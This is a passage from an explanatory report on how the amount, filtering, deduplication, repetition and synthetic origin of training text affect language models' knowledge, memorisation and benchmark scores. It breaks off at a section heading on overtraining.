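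OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, described the model's reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation as "rudimentary".

With GPT-3, OpenAI focused on the few-shot setting, in which the prompt includes several solved examples of the task. The model's parameters don't change, so anything it learns from the examples lasts only for that prompt. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks rose with model size in every setting, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. GPT-3 beat the best specially trained systems on some tasks, but not on SuperGLUE.

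*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, compares eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens. The smallest model made less use of the examples in its prompt than the largest, even though both had processed the same amount of text, so plenty of text was not enough without a large model. Because the amount of text did not vary, the comparison does not show whether the largest model would have learned from examples after training on a tenth as much.

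### The kind of data that produces learning from examples

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model's ability to learn from examples in its input depends on how its training data are distributed. The experiments used images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed a small transformer eight characters with their labels, then another character whose label it had to predict. The labels stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise them. In some sequences, called bursty, the final character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could also find the answer in the sequence.

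In the test for learning from examples, the model received four examples each of two characters that were absent from training, with labels assigned at random. Models did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty. They also did better when the training data had 1,600 different characters instead of 100, which made each one rarer. Learning from examples required both conditions. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not acquire this ability from the same data, so the network's design mattered too.

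Models that learned well from examples were usually worse at remembering the labels from training. But when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages, one model could do both, although it never learned the labels of the rarest characters.

Text has both properties that models needed in Chan and colleagues' experiments to learn from examples in the prompt. Curran and Osborne found in 2002 that words such as "tightness" occur in clusters, and every large corpus contains many rare words. It is therefore plausible that ordinary text teaches models this ability, but the experiments used images and did not test how much text is needed. The distribution of text cannot be sufficient by itself, because models trained on the BabyLM corpus, which is also natural language, often did no better than chance with examples in the prompt.

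### Facts and the documents that mention them

The effect of data is much clearer for factual knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two sets of general-knowledge questions. They used a program to find the names in 2.1 terabytes of training text and link each one to a database entry, so that different names for the same person counted as one. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

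Counting only documents that mention Dante works badly for rare facts, though it would have been simpler. When fewer than five documents contained both names, the number that mentioned either one alone had no relation to accuracy. Even documents with both names are often irrelevant. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained some of it.

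BLOOM is a family of multilingual models whose training text is public. In tests, the largest model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when the training text contained about 10 relevant documents and over 55 percent when it contained about 10,000. That is a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest, which had 560 million parameters.

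Questions about rare facts were not harder to understand. Kandpal and his co-authors checked this by looking at the answers of people who had the relevant text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest related documents in the training data.

#### Removing the documents

The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, Google's cleaned web text. They then grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had, chose 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to the chosen questions, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate than the original on questions that had had many relevant documents. On questions that had had few, both models did badly and the difference was small.

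This is good evidence that the model's knowledge came from the documents, but the deletions removed about 30 percent of C4, so the second model also had less training overall. A third model, trained as a control after deleting a random 30 percent, would have shown how much of the loss in accuracy came from the reduced training. The experiment also compared training on all the relevant documents with training on none, so it does not measure what a tenfold increase would add.

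#### Would more text fill the gaps?

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger training sets would help much with rare facts. If mentions of a fact grew in proportion to the text, five times as much text would add about 7 points, at 10 points for each tenfold increase in mentions. Collecting text from different sources might not help either, because the same facts are rare almost everywhere. The researchers ranked questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five training sets and found very similar rankings, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

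Larger models would recall rare facts better, but the improvement with size is slow. "Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" extends BLOOM's trend on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimates that matching people would take over 10¹⁸ parameters. Its introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example of the size required. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because the largest model tested had fewer than 10¹² parameters. Giving the model a relevant passage from Wikipedia worked much better, especially for rare facts.

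Training sets have since grown to over 15 trillion tokens, but models are still less accurate about rarely mentioned subjects. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B writes biographies, a smaller share of its claims is correct for people who are rarely mentioned. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of published works on a topic explained 60 percent of the variation in accuracy. In three of the four model families, ten times as many parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten times as many works on a topic raised it by only 0.08. However, the number of works is a rough substitute for the number of training documents, and a topic with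 more works also has more facts to learn.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Li (2026) of the company Pine AI, tests more directly whether newer models store more knowledge. It put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size. The estimated improvement was 1.6 percentage points a year, with a 95 percent interval from a slight decline to a gain of 4 points.

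This is surprising, because developers increased their training text considerably over those years. One explanation is that models run out of room. Li cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, or 18 to 32 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes. Much of that text is repetitive and would compress well, but most of its details still could not fit. If this explanation is right, a model's size determines how many facts it learns, and which ones it learns depends largely on how often they are mentioned. Newer models may also have used capacity for other things, such as code and mathematics, or their developers may have filtered out pages with obscure facts.

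### Tracing an answer to its sources

Counting documents can reveal a pattern across thousands of questions, but not where a particular sentence came from. For that purpose, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens for exact matches with a model's answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the positions in the text beforehand by what follows each one, as in an alphabetical index. The tool then displays the documents that contain the longest and most unusual matches.

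In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found web pages with almost the same sentence. In another, the model solved a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data. That line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is common in textbooks and exercises, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen the problem before, or that it could not have done the calculation without having seen that line.

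Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool finds as the cause of an answer. A model might have learned a fact from hundreds of differently worded pages that the tool would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same limitation in code, where renaming variables breaks up the exact matches, so the tool often misses the source of longer pieces. A trace can prove that a phrase was in the training data, but tracing cannot prove that an idea is new.

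### Verbatim memorisation

Models also reproduce long passages from their training data exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They mainly tested EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, and deliberately chose many passages that appear in it more than once.

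| What differed | Comparison | Passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 50 tokens, 6-billion-parameter model | 33% |
| | 450 tokens, same model | 65% |
| Training text | GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the Pile | 40% |
| | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on WebText | about 6% |
| Training task, passages repeated 100 times | GPT-Neo, predicting the next token | 53.6% |
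| | T5 of similar size, filling in hidden tokens | 3.5% |

GPT-2 had not been trained on the Pile, so the 6 percent of passages it completed is a rough estimate of how many a model can complete without having memorised them. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Among the GPT-Neo models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of reproduced passages by 19 percentage points. The models were also more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the training data, and they rarely reproduced those that occurred only a few times.

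The percentages in the table are high because of how the researchers chose the passages. In a random sample with prompts of 950 tokens, the largest model reproduced 7 percent of the passages and GPT-2 reproduced 2 percent. From such tests, the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 percent of the Pile.

How much a model memorises depends on more than its size. Meta's OPT models were trained on text that overlaps with the Pile but contains fewer duplicates. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was because duplicates had been removed or because the text differed in other ways. *FictionalQA* (2025) avoids some of this uncertainty by using invented documents that no model can have seen before. It reports that models could reproduce almost none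 of this text at first but quickly memorised it when trained on it repeatedly. They still could not complete similar documents kept out of training.

More recent models have memorised much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which Llama 3.1 70B reproduced long parts of some copyrighted books. A larger model can store more, and a well-known book may occur many times in a web crawl, in full or in quotations, so this result does not show that growth in training text causes more memorisation. If a developer adds only new text and keeps the model the same size, the model has less capacity for each passage.

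### Other languages, code and test questions

Web-scale training sets contain material that nobody chose to include. Saphra and colleagues note that any large corpus is multilingual by accident, and that models built mainly for English can therefore handle many other languages to some degree. Even a small share of a very large corpus can be a lot of text. If 0.1 percent of a trillion tokens were Dutch, the model would have a billion Dutch tokens, about eight times as many as in the entire BNC.

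Code gets into training sets in the same way, through tutorials and forum posts. It is hard to tell how much models learned from these pages, because developers soon began adding code on purpose, as EleutherAI did for the Pile and Meta did for Llama 3.

Training on web text also makes progress harder to measure, because many benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. If a model saw the questions in training, its score partly measures memory. This problem, called contamination, already existed with GPT-2. One of its tests asked for missing words from children's books, and Radford and his co-authors found that one of those books, *The Jungle Book*, was in WebText, GPT-2's training set. They reported results on another part of the benchmark that had no significant overlap.

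Outsiders can't check whether the training data contains test material when a developer keeps that data secret. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that this makes it impossible to tell whether a model has learned to solve a type of problem or is recalling the answer. Saphra and colleagues cite studies that found illusory gains from contamination in code generation and in puzzles about what other people believe. They conclude that models are clearly improving, but that nobody can say precisely by how much. Contamination is a particular problem when researchers measure the effect of more data, because a larger crawl is also more likely to contain the test.

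### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities seem to appear only in large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Typical examples are tasks with several reasoning steps, on which models score no better than chance up to a certain size and then improve quickly.

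Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps in language models' accuracy result from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that accuracy can rise abruptly while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly, for example when a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Probability of a fully correct answer |
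|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

A researcher who tested only the models in the first and fifth rows would see an ability appear suddenly, but measuring the probability of each token would show steady progress.

This explains some jumps, but critics say that smooth measures can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, objects to two of the measures used to argue that the jumps are illusory. One is the probability of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It can rise without the model getting better at choosing between the options, because the probabilities of the wrong options can rise just as much.

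The other measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question and each is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100 percent has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that always gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

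*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also found jumps that remained under a smooth measure. It compared the scores of models from repeated training runs on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and found that the models fell into separate better and worse groups. The groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the questions instead of accuracy, and in some cases they appeared only in the loss. The models' general pre-training loss showed no such groups. A jump between two model sizes could therefore partly reflect luck if researchers trained only one model of each size.

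The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that a sudden rise in accuracy need not mean a sudden change inside the model. The rise from 0.1 to 60 percent still matters to someone who needs a completely correct answer, but it is easier to predict if researchers also measure the probabilities.

### Abilities and loss

Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, a definition quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). They found that performance on some tasks began to improve only after loss had fallen to a certain level. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models trained on artificial sequences. The larger of these models acquired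 an ability after fewer training examples, but models of every size acquired it at about the same loss.

If an ability depends only on a model's loss, whether the developer reached that loss with more text or more parameters, researchers can indirectly estimate what more text contributes. By the Chinchilla formula, going from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to Llama 3's 15 trillion lowers the loss by 0.10 to 0.15 nats. An ability would appear because of the additional text if its threshold, the loss at which it appears, falls within that drop. To identify those abilities, researchers would have to measure the thresholds on the same test text with the same tokenizer.

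Loss is also becoming easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's loss on one dataset to predict its loss on another. The method has worked for models with up to about 20 times the compute of those used to fit it. Predicting task scores from loss is harder, especially when the task depends on rare facts, which hardly affect the average loss.

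## Experiments on filtering, repeating and generating text

The Chinchilla formula treats all training tokens alike, whether they come from a textbook or a page of adverts. Researchers test this assumption by training identical models on equal numbers of tokens and changing only the source of the text or how often it is repeated. On a test of knowledge, models trained on well-chosen web pages have matched models trained on seven or eight times as much ordinary text. Four passes through a training set are nearly as good as one pass through four times as much text, but later passes add less and less, and too many make the model worse.

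### From a raw crawl to a training set

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports how much of Common Crawl remained after each step in building RefinedWeb. This English training set of about 5 trillion tokens was made for the Falcon models of an institute in Abu Dhabi.

| Step | What it removes | Share of Common Crawl left |
|---|---|---|
| Address check, text extraction, language identification | Pages from 4.6 million blocked domains, menus and adverts, pages not in English | 48% |
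| Quality rules | Repetitive pages, lists of keywords, leftover buttons and counters | 23% |
| Removal of duplicates | Near-copies of pages, repeated passages | just over 10% |

These shares are approximate, because the team counted documents in the early steps and tokens in the later ones.

Common Crawl's plain-text versions of pages still contain menus and adverts, so the RefinedWeb team used a stricter program to extract the text from the original pages. A second program then identified each page's language from short sequences of characters. This step accounted for most of the pages removed before the quality rules were applied.

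Simple quality rules delete a page if too many of its lines repeat, or if its length or its ratio of symbols to words is unusual. Another rule deletes individual lines such as "3 likes", and drops the whole page if such lines make up more than 5 percent of it. The team did not train a program to judge quality, because such a program might have introduced biases.

Later developers did use such programs, called quality classifiers, and discarded much more text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, started with 240 trillion tokens, everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. Their final set, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the original. Their classifier alone rejected nine tenths of the documents that had passed the earlier steps.

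### Removing duplicates

Identical pages are easy to find, but many copies differ in a date or a name. MinHash is the usual method for finding these. A program lists every run of five words in a document, converts each run to a number with a fixed formula, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. The program repeats this with many formulas, which gives each document a short list of numbers that it can compare quickly with other lists.

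Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, used 112 formulas in 14 groups of eight for its FineWeb set. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For documents with a share *s* of their runs in common, the probability of this is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The method has a 5 percent chance of matching two documents that share half their runs of words, 77 percent if they share three quarters and over 99.9 percent if they share nine tenths. It therefore catches nearly all close copies and keeps most pages that are only loosely similar.

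The RefinedWeb team applied its quality rules and duplicate removal to four other training sets and trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens of each. Removing duplicates raised average accuracy on six tasks for all four sets. It cut 45 percent of the text from the Pile and raised accuracy from 53.4 to 54.5 percent. It cut 61 percent from a version of OSCAR, a web collection, that still had all its duplicates, and raised accuracy from 52.7 to 55.6 percent. The quality rules improved accuracy less reliably and slightly lowered it for that version of OSCAR.

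Removing more duplicates does not always produce better training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates across all the snapshots reduced this to 4 trillion, but a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained on the text with duplicates left in. When the team removed duplicates only within each snapshot, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on these did as well as one trained on RefinedWeb.

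To find out why, they took a 2013 snapshot and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the thorough method had kept, and another on text it had removed, after taking out the duplicates within that text. The second model did better. The kept text contained more adverts, badly formatted pages and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, while much of the junk appears only once. Keeping one copy of everything then gives junk a larger share of the training set.

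FineWeb therefore contains many pages several times. Deduplicating across snapshots would have left only about 4 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens. If the later filters removed repeated and unrepeated text at the same rate, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens include only about 3 trillion tokens of distinct text. One pass through FineWeb trains a model on some pages dozens of times.

### Filtered web text against hand-picked sources

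EleutherAI had put hand-picked sources in the Pile because developers thought web pages alone were not good enough. RefinedWeb was a direct test of this belief because it contained only web pages and left out sites such as Wikipedia. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, in percent.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
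| The Pile | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| C4 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| RefinedWeb, before quality rules | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| RefinedWeb, before removing duplicates | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| RefinedWeb, final | 56.2 | 59.8 |

The unfiltered web text was slightly worse than the Pile, and the filtered text was better. RefinedWeb's lead over Google's C4 is small enough to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues made many more comparisons of this kind in DataComp-LM, which is also a competition. Every entrant chooses text from the same pool and trains a model on it with the same program and settings. The main score averages results on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

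| What differed | Better choice | Worse choice |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Stricter program: 24.5 | Common Crawl's plain text: 20.7 |
| Selection of pages | Classifier: 30.2 | No further selection: 27.5 |
| Classifier's examples of good text | Instructions and explanations: 41.0 | Wikipedia: 35.7 |
| Share of documents kept | Top 10 percent: 41.0 | Top 20 percent: 38.7 |

The scores in the first two rows are lower because they come from smaller models. The highest-scoring classifier is a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages. The other half, the examples of good text, were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Selecting the pages that others were most likely to link to scored 26.1, lower than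 no further selection.

DataComp-LM also tested whether hand-picked sources still help once the web text is well filtered. Replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from a question-and-answer site raised the score by 2.2 points for C4 but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. People's judgements of a page's quality were also of limited use for finding good training text. This suggests that the pages a careful reader would choose are not necessarily the best ones for training a model. It is little evidence of how well the BNC's builders chose texts, since their aim was to represent British English.

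#### How much ordinary text a good selection is worth

Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. It scored 50.8 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test, while Meta's Llama 2 of the same size scored 45.8 after training on 2 trillion tokens, more than seven times as much text. The selected text may not account for the whole difference, because the two developers also used different training programs. Another of Li and colleagues' models, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens mostly from DCLM-Baseline, scored 63.7, close to the 66.2 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on nearly six times as much text.

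Hugging Face got a similar result with a classifier for educational value. A Llama 3 model rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and the team trained the classifier, which runs faster, on most of these ratings. Keeping only pages rated 3 or higher reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to a 1.3-trillion-token set called FineWeb-Edu. The team then compared models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, while the FineWeb model scored 33 and 46 percent. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best web set on this test, needed 300 billion, about eight times as many. But guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, so this ratio comes from models that could answer few of the questions without guessing.

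Copied test questions don't seem to explain the gains. When Li and colleagues deleted the passages in DCLM-Baseline that matched MMLU questions and answers, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. A more serious limitation is that these ratios apply to one kind of test. FineWeb-Edu has less text about business, entertainment and travel than FineWeb. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predict Wikipedia, scientific papers and code better, but ordinary web pages and Reddit posts worse. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were weaker at code and mathematics than at language tasks. Using a classifier to select explanatory text probably helps most on tests of the facts that such text explains.

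The findings from small models seem to hold for somewhat larger ones. Li and colleagues ranked ten methods using models of 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and the scores at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.96. They did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters. Several newer datasets, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, use their benchmark or methods.

### Training on the same text several times

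A developer who filters strictly may have too little text for a single training pass and have to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained over 400 models to measure how much repetition harms performance. The largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss only 0.5 percent higher when trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens than when trained for one pass on 178 billion.

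They assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what remains in a token each time it sees it, so each repetition is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up these shrinking values gives approximately this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D′ is the effective amount of data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have the same value.
- U is the number of distinct tokens.
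- R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of passes.
- R* is a constant that sets how quickly the value of repetition fades. The best fit was 15.4, which means that each repetition is worth about 6 percent less than the previous one.

The researchers replaced D with D′ in the Chinchilla formula and made a similar adjustment for models that are too large for their text.

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the distinct text | Average value of a repeated token |
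|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0 |

By this formula, a repeated text is never worth more than new text 16.4 times its size. In practice, too much repetition makes a model memorise the text and predict new text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues left most models harmed in this way out of the fit, because a developer can stop training earlier. A model with 146 million parameters, trained on 100 million distinct tokens (slightly fewer than in the BNC), did best after 59 passes.

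#### A less favourable estimate

A newer study, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), found that repeated text loses its value sooner. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text. They also trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, so they could determine the value of repetition directly from measured losses instead of from a fitted formula.

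A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, close to the earlier estimate. After that, the value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. With eight passes, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average in runs of 5 tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 of a fresh token in runs of 300. Their average value fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs of 300. The earlier formula predicts about 25 passes for every model.

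About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass through the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. The earlier formula cannot represent such cases, which may explain part of the disagreement. The models also differed in size, text and training method, so it is unclear which estimate is better for a large model. Chai and Xiong's fitted rule would allow about 17 passes at the 1,900 tokens per parameter of the smaller Llama 3, but this is far outside the range they tested.

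Their results also help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether repetition harms larger models more. If the amount of distinct text is fixed, a larger model has less of it per parameter, and the best number of passes over the text falls. In their tests, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. But if the distinct text grows in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changes.

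The order of the repeats also matters. Repeating each portion of the text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats over the whole training run. At four bytes per token, that is over 1 nat per token. Two developers could therefore report the same number of distinct tokens and the same number of passes, yet have very different models.

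#### Combining repetition with filtering and code

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried to make up for missing text with computer code. Replacing up to half of the English text with Python did not lower average scores on 19 English tasks. They suggest doubling the data with code and then repeating everything four times, which they expect to be as good as having eight times as much text. They tested the two methods only separately, so the factor of eight is an estimate.

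The team also tried filtering text before repeating it. They kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted most easily, and trained on it for nearly two passes. Scores were better than after one pass over the unfiltered text. Removing duplicates and repeating the remaining text four times did not help, in contrast to the RefinedWeb results. This may be because the team started with C4, from which Google had already removed most duplicates.

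A developer could likewise train a model on 15 trillion tokens by making between 11 and 12 passes over FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion. By the formula, that would be worth about 11 trillion fresh tokens of the same quality. The loss of a quarter is small compared with the eightfold advantage on MMLU. But FineWeb-Edu already contains many repeated pages from different snapshots, so the model would train on some of them far more than 12 times, and the true loss would probably be larger.

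### Limited text and unlimited compute

The experiments above mostly used standard training settings, which developers chose for models that see each text once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model can perform when trained on only 200 million tokens, about 1.6 times the size of the BNC, with unlimited computation. With standard settings, extra passes over the data and extra parameters both eventually raised the loss.

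Stronger weight decay, the setting that keeps parameters from growing large, solved much of this problem. The best value for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. This result supports the suspicion of Samuel and colleagues, in their work on the BNC, that poor settings had held back earlier models trained on small corpora. With the new settings, loss fell steadily as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers extended the curve and estimated that even an infinitely large model would not reach a loss below 3.43 nats.

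Training several models and combining their predictions worked better. The models start from different random parameters and are trained on the text in different orders, so they learn somewhat different things. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of such models combined was 3.34 nats, or 3.27 after the team tuned the settings for the combination.

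Increasing both the size and the number of models gave an even lower estimate, and standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. This figure is an extrapolation to unlimited compute, so no developer could obtain the full gain, but some of it is achievable in practice. When the researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight combined models, it kept 83 percent of their advantage.

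The researchers also tested the method by training an existing model further on mathematical web text. Combined models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a standard run on all 73 billion, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. That is more than three times the gain in their main experiment, but the model had already learned a great deal before this training, and the standard run used settings from earlier work. Neither ratio is evidence about training sets of trillions of tokens. The researchers predict from their curves that the gain persists with more text, but this would need to be tested on much larger sets.

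### Text written by models

Developers can also enlarge a training set with text written by models. The main concern is model collapse, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes as a gradual decline in performance when models train repeatedly on their own output. The paper attributes the decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data, and cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among those who drew attention to the risk.

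An n-gram model gives a simple example of this loss. Suppose it generates a new corpus as long as the one it was trained on, the next model trains only on the new corpus, and so on. A phrase that occurs once in the original corpus will occur once on average in the new one, but it has a 37 percent chance of being absent. If it is absent, a model that relies only on counts can never produce it again. After five generations, about 73 percent of such phrases have disappeared, while nearly all common phrases remain. Neural models can produce phrases they have not seen, so they need not lose material at this rate, but rare facts and expressions are at risk for the same reason.

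*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when the models' output was added to the original text instead of replacing it. In the n-gram example, a rare phrase cannot disappear because every later model still trains on the original corpus. Keeping the original text is closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete human text they already have.

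Adding synthetic text can make a model worse even when it does not cause collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which models trained on the accumulated mixture of real and synthetic text did worse than a model trained only on real data. One reason is that the real share keeps shrinking. If each generation adds as much text as there was at the start, only a tenth of the mixture is real after nine generations. The paper cites another approach in which developers add only the newest model's output to the real text. This also avoids collapse as long as the synthetic share is small.

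These experiments used synthetic text differently from how developers use it now. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* added each model's output to the training set unfiltered and left selection by people to future work. Developers can discard bad output, and they can have a model rewrite existing documents instead of inventing new ones. A rewritten web page takes its facts from the original, so it can preserve rare information that a model writing freely would miss, though the model may introduce errors. The results on collapse therefore do not show that Arcee was wrong to train Trinity Large on a mixture that was nearly half synthetic.

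They also do not show how useful synthetic text is compared with ordinary text, because none of them compares the two token for token, as Chai and Xiong did with repeated and fresh tokens. A fair test of rewritten pages would train one model on the rewritten versions and another on the original pages, repeated until both models had processed the same number of tokens. Arcee's use of 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large suggests that it thought them worth producing, but does not show how many tokens of human text they replaced.

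## Data growth beside compute and algorithms in measuring AI progress

Forecasters who estimate how fast AI will improve usually combine growth in training text, growth in training compute and improvement in algorithms. Economists use a similar method, called growth accounting, to divide a country's economic growth between labour, capital and technology. The division is harder for language models because the trends overlap. Training compute depends partly on the amount of text, and most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better text.

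### How much text the growth in compute calls for

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. By the square-root rule, compute-optimal text would have grown about 2.2 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues measured a similar rate of 2.4. Epoch AI's figure of 3.7 is well above the 2.2 rate, while the largest disclosed training sets have grown only 1.4 times a year since April 2024.

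Individual models deviate much more from the rule. The table compares the amount of text they were trained on with the compute-optimal amount at 20 tokens per parameter, based on compute figures from Epoch AI's database.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal tokens | Tokens used | Used / optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.0 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 0.3 |
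| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Apr 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 trillion | 36 trillion | 9.0 |

Compute grew about 120-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which alone would raise the optimal amount of training text 11-fold. Meta used over 50 times as much text as OpenAI had. The remaining factor of nearly 5 came from splitting compute differently between model size and text, since OpenAI had used less than a third of the optimal amount of text and Meta used more than the optimum. Part of the measured growth in training sets was therefore a one-time correction for having used too little text.

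### Overtraining

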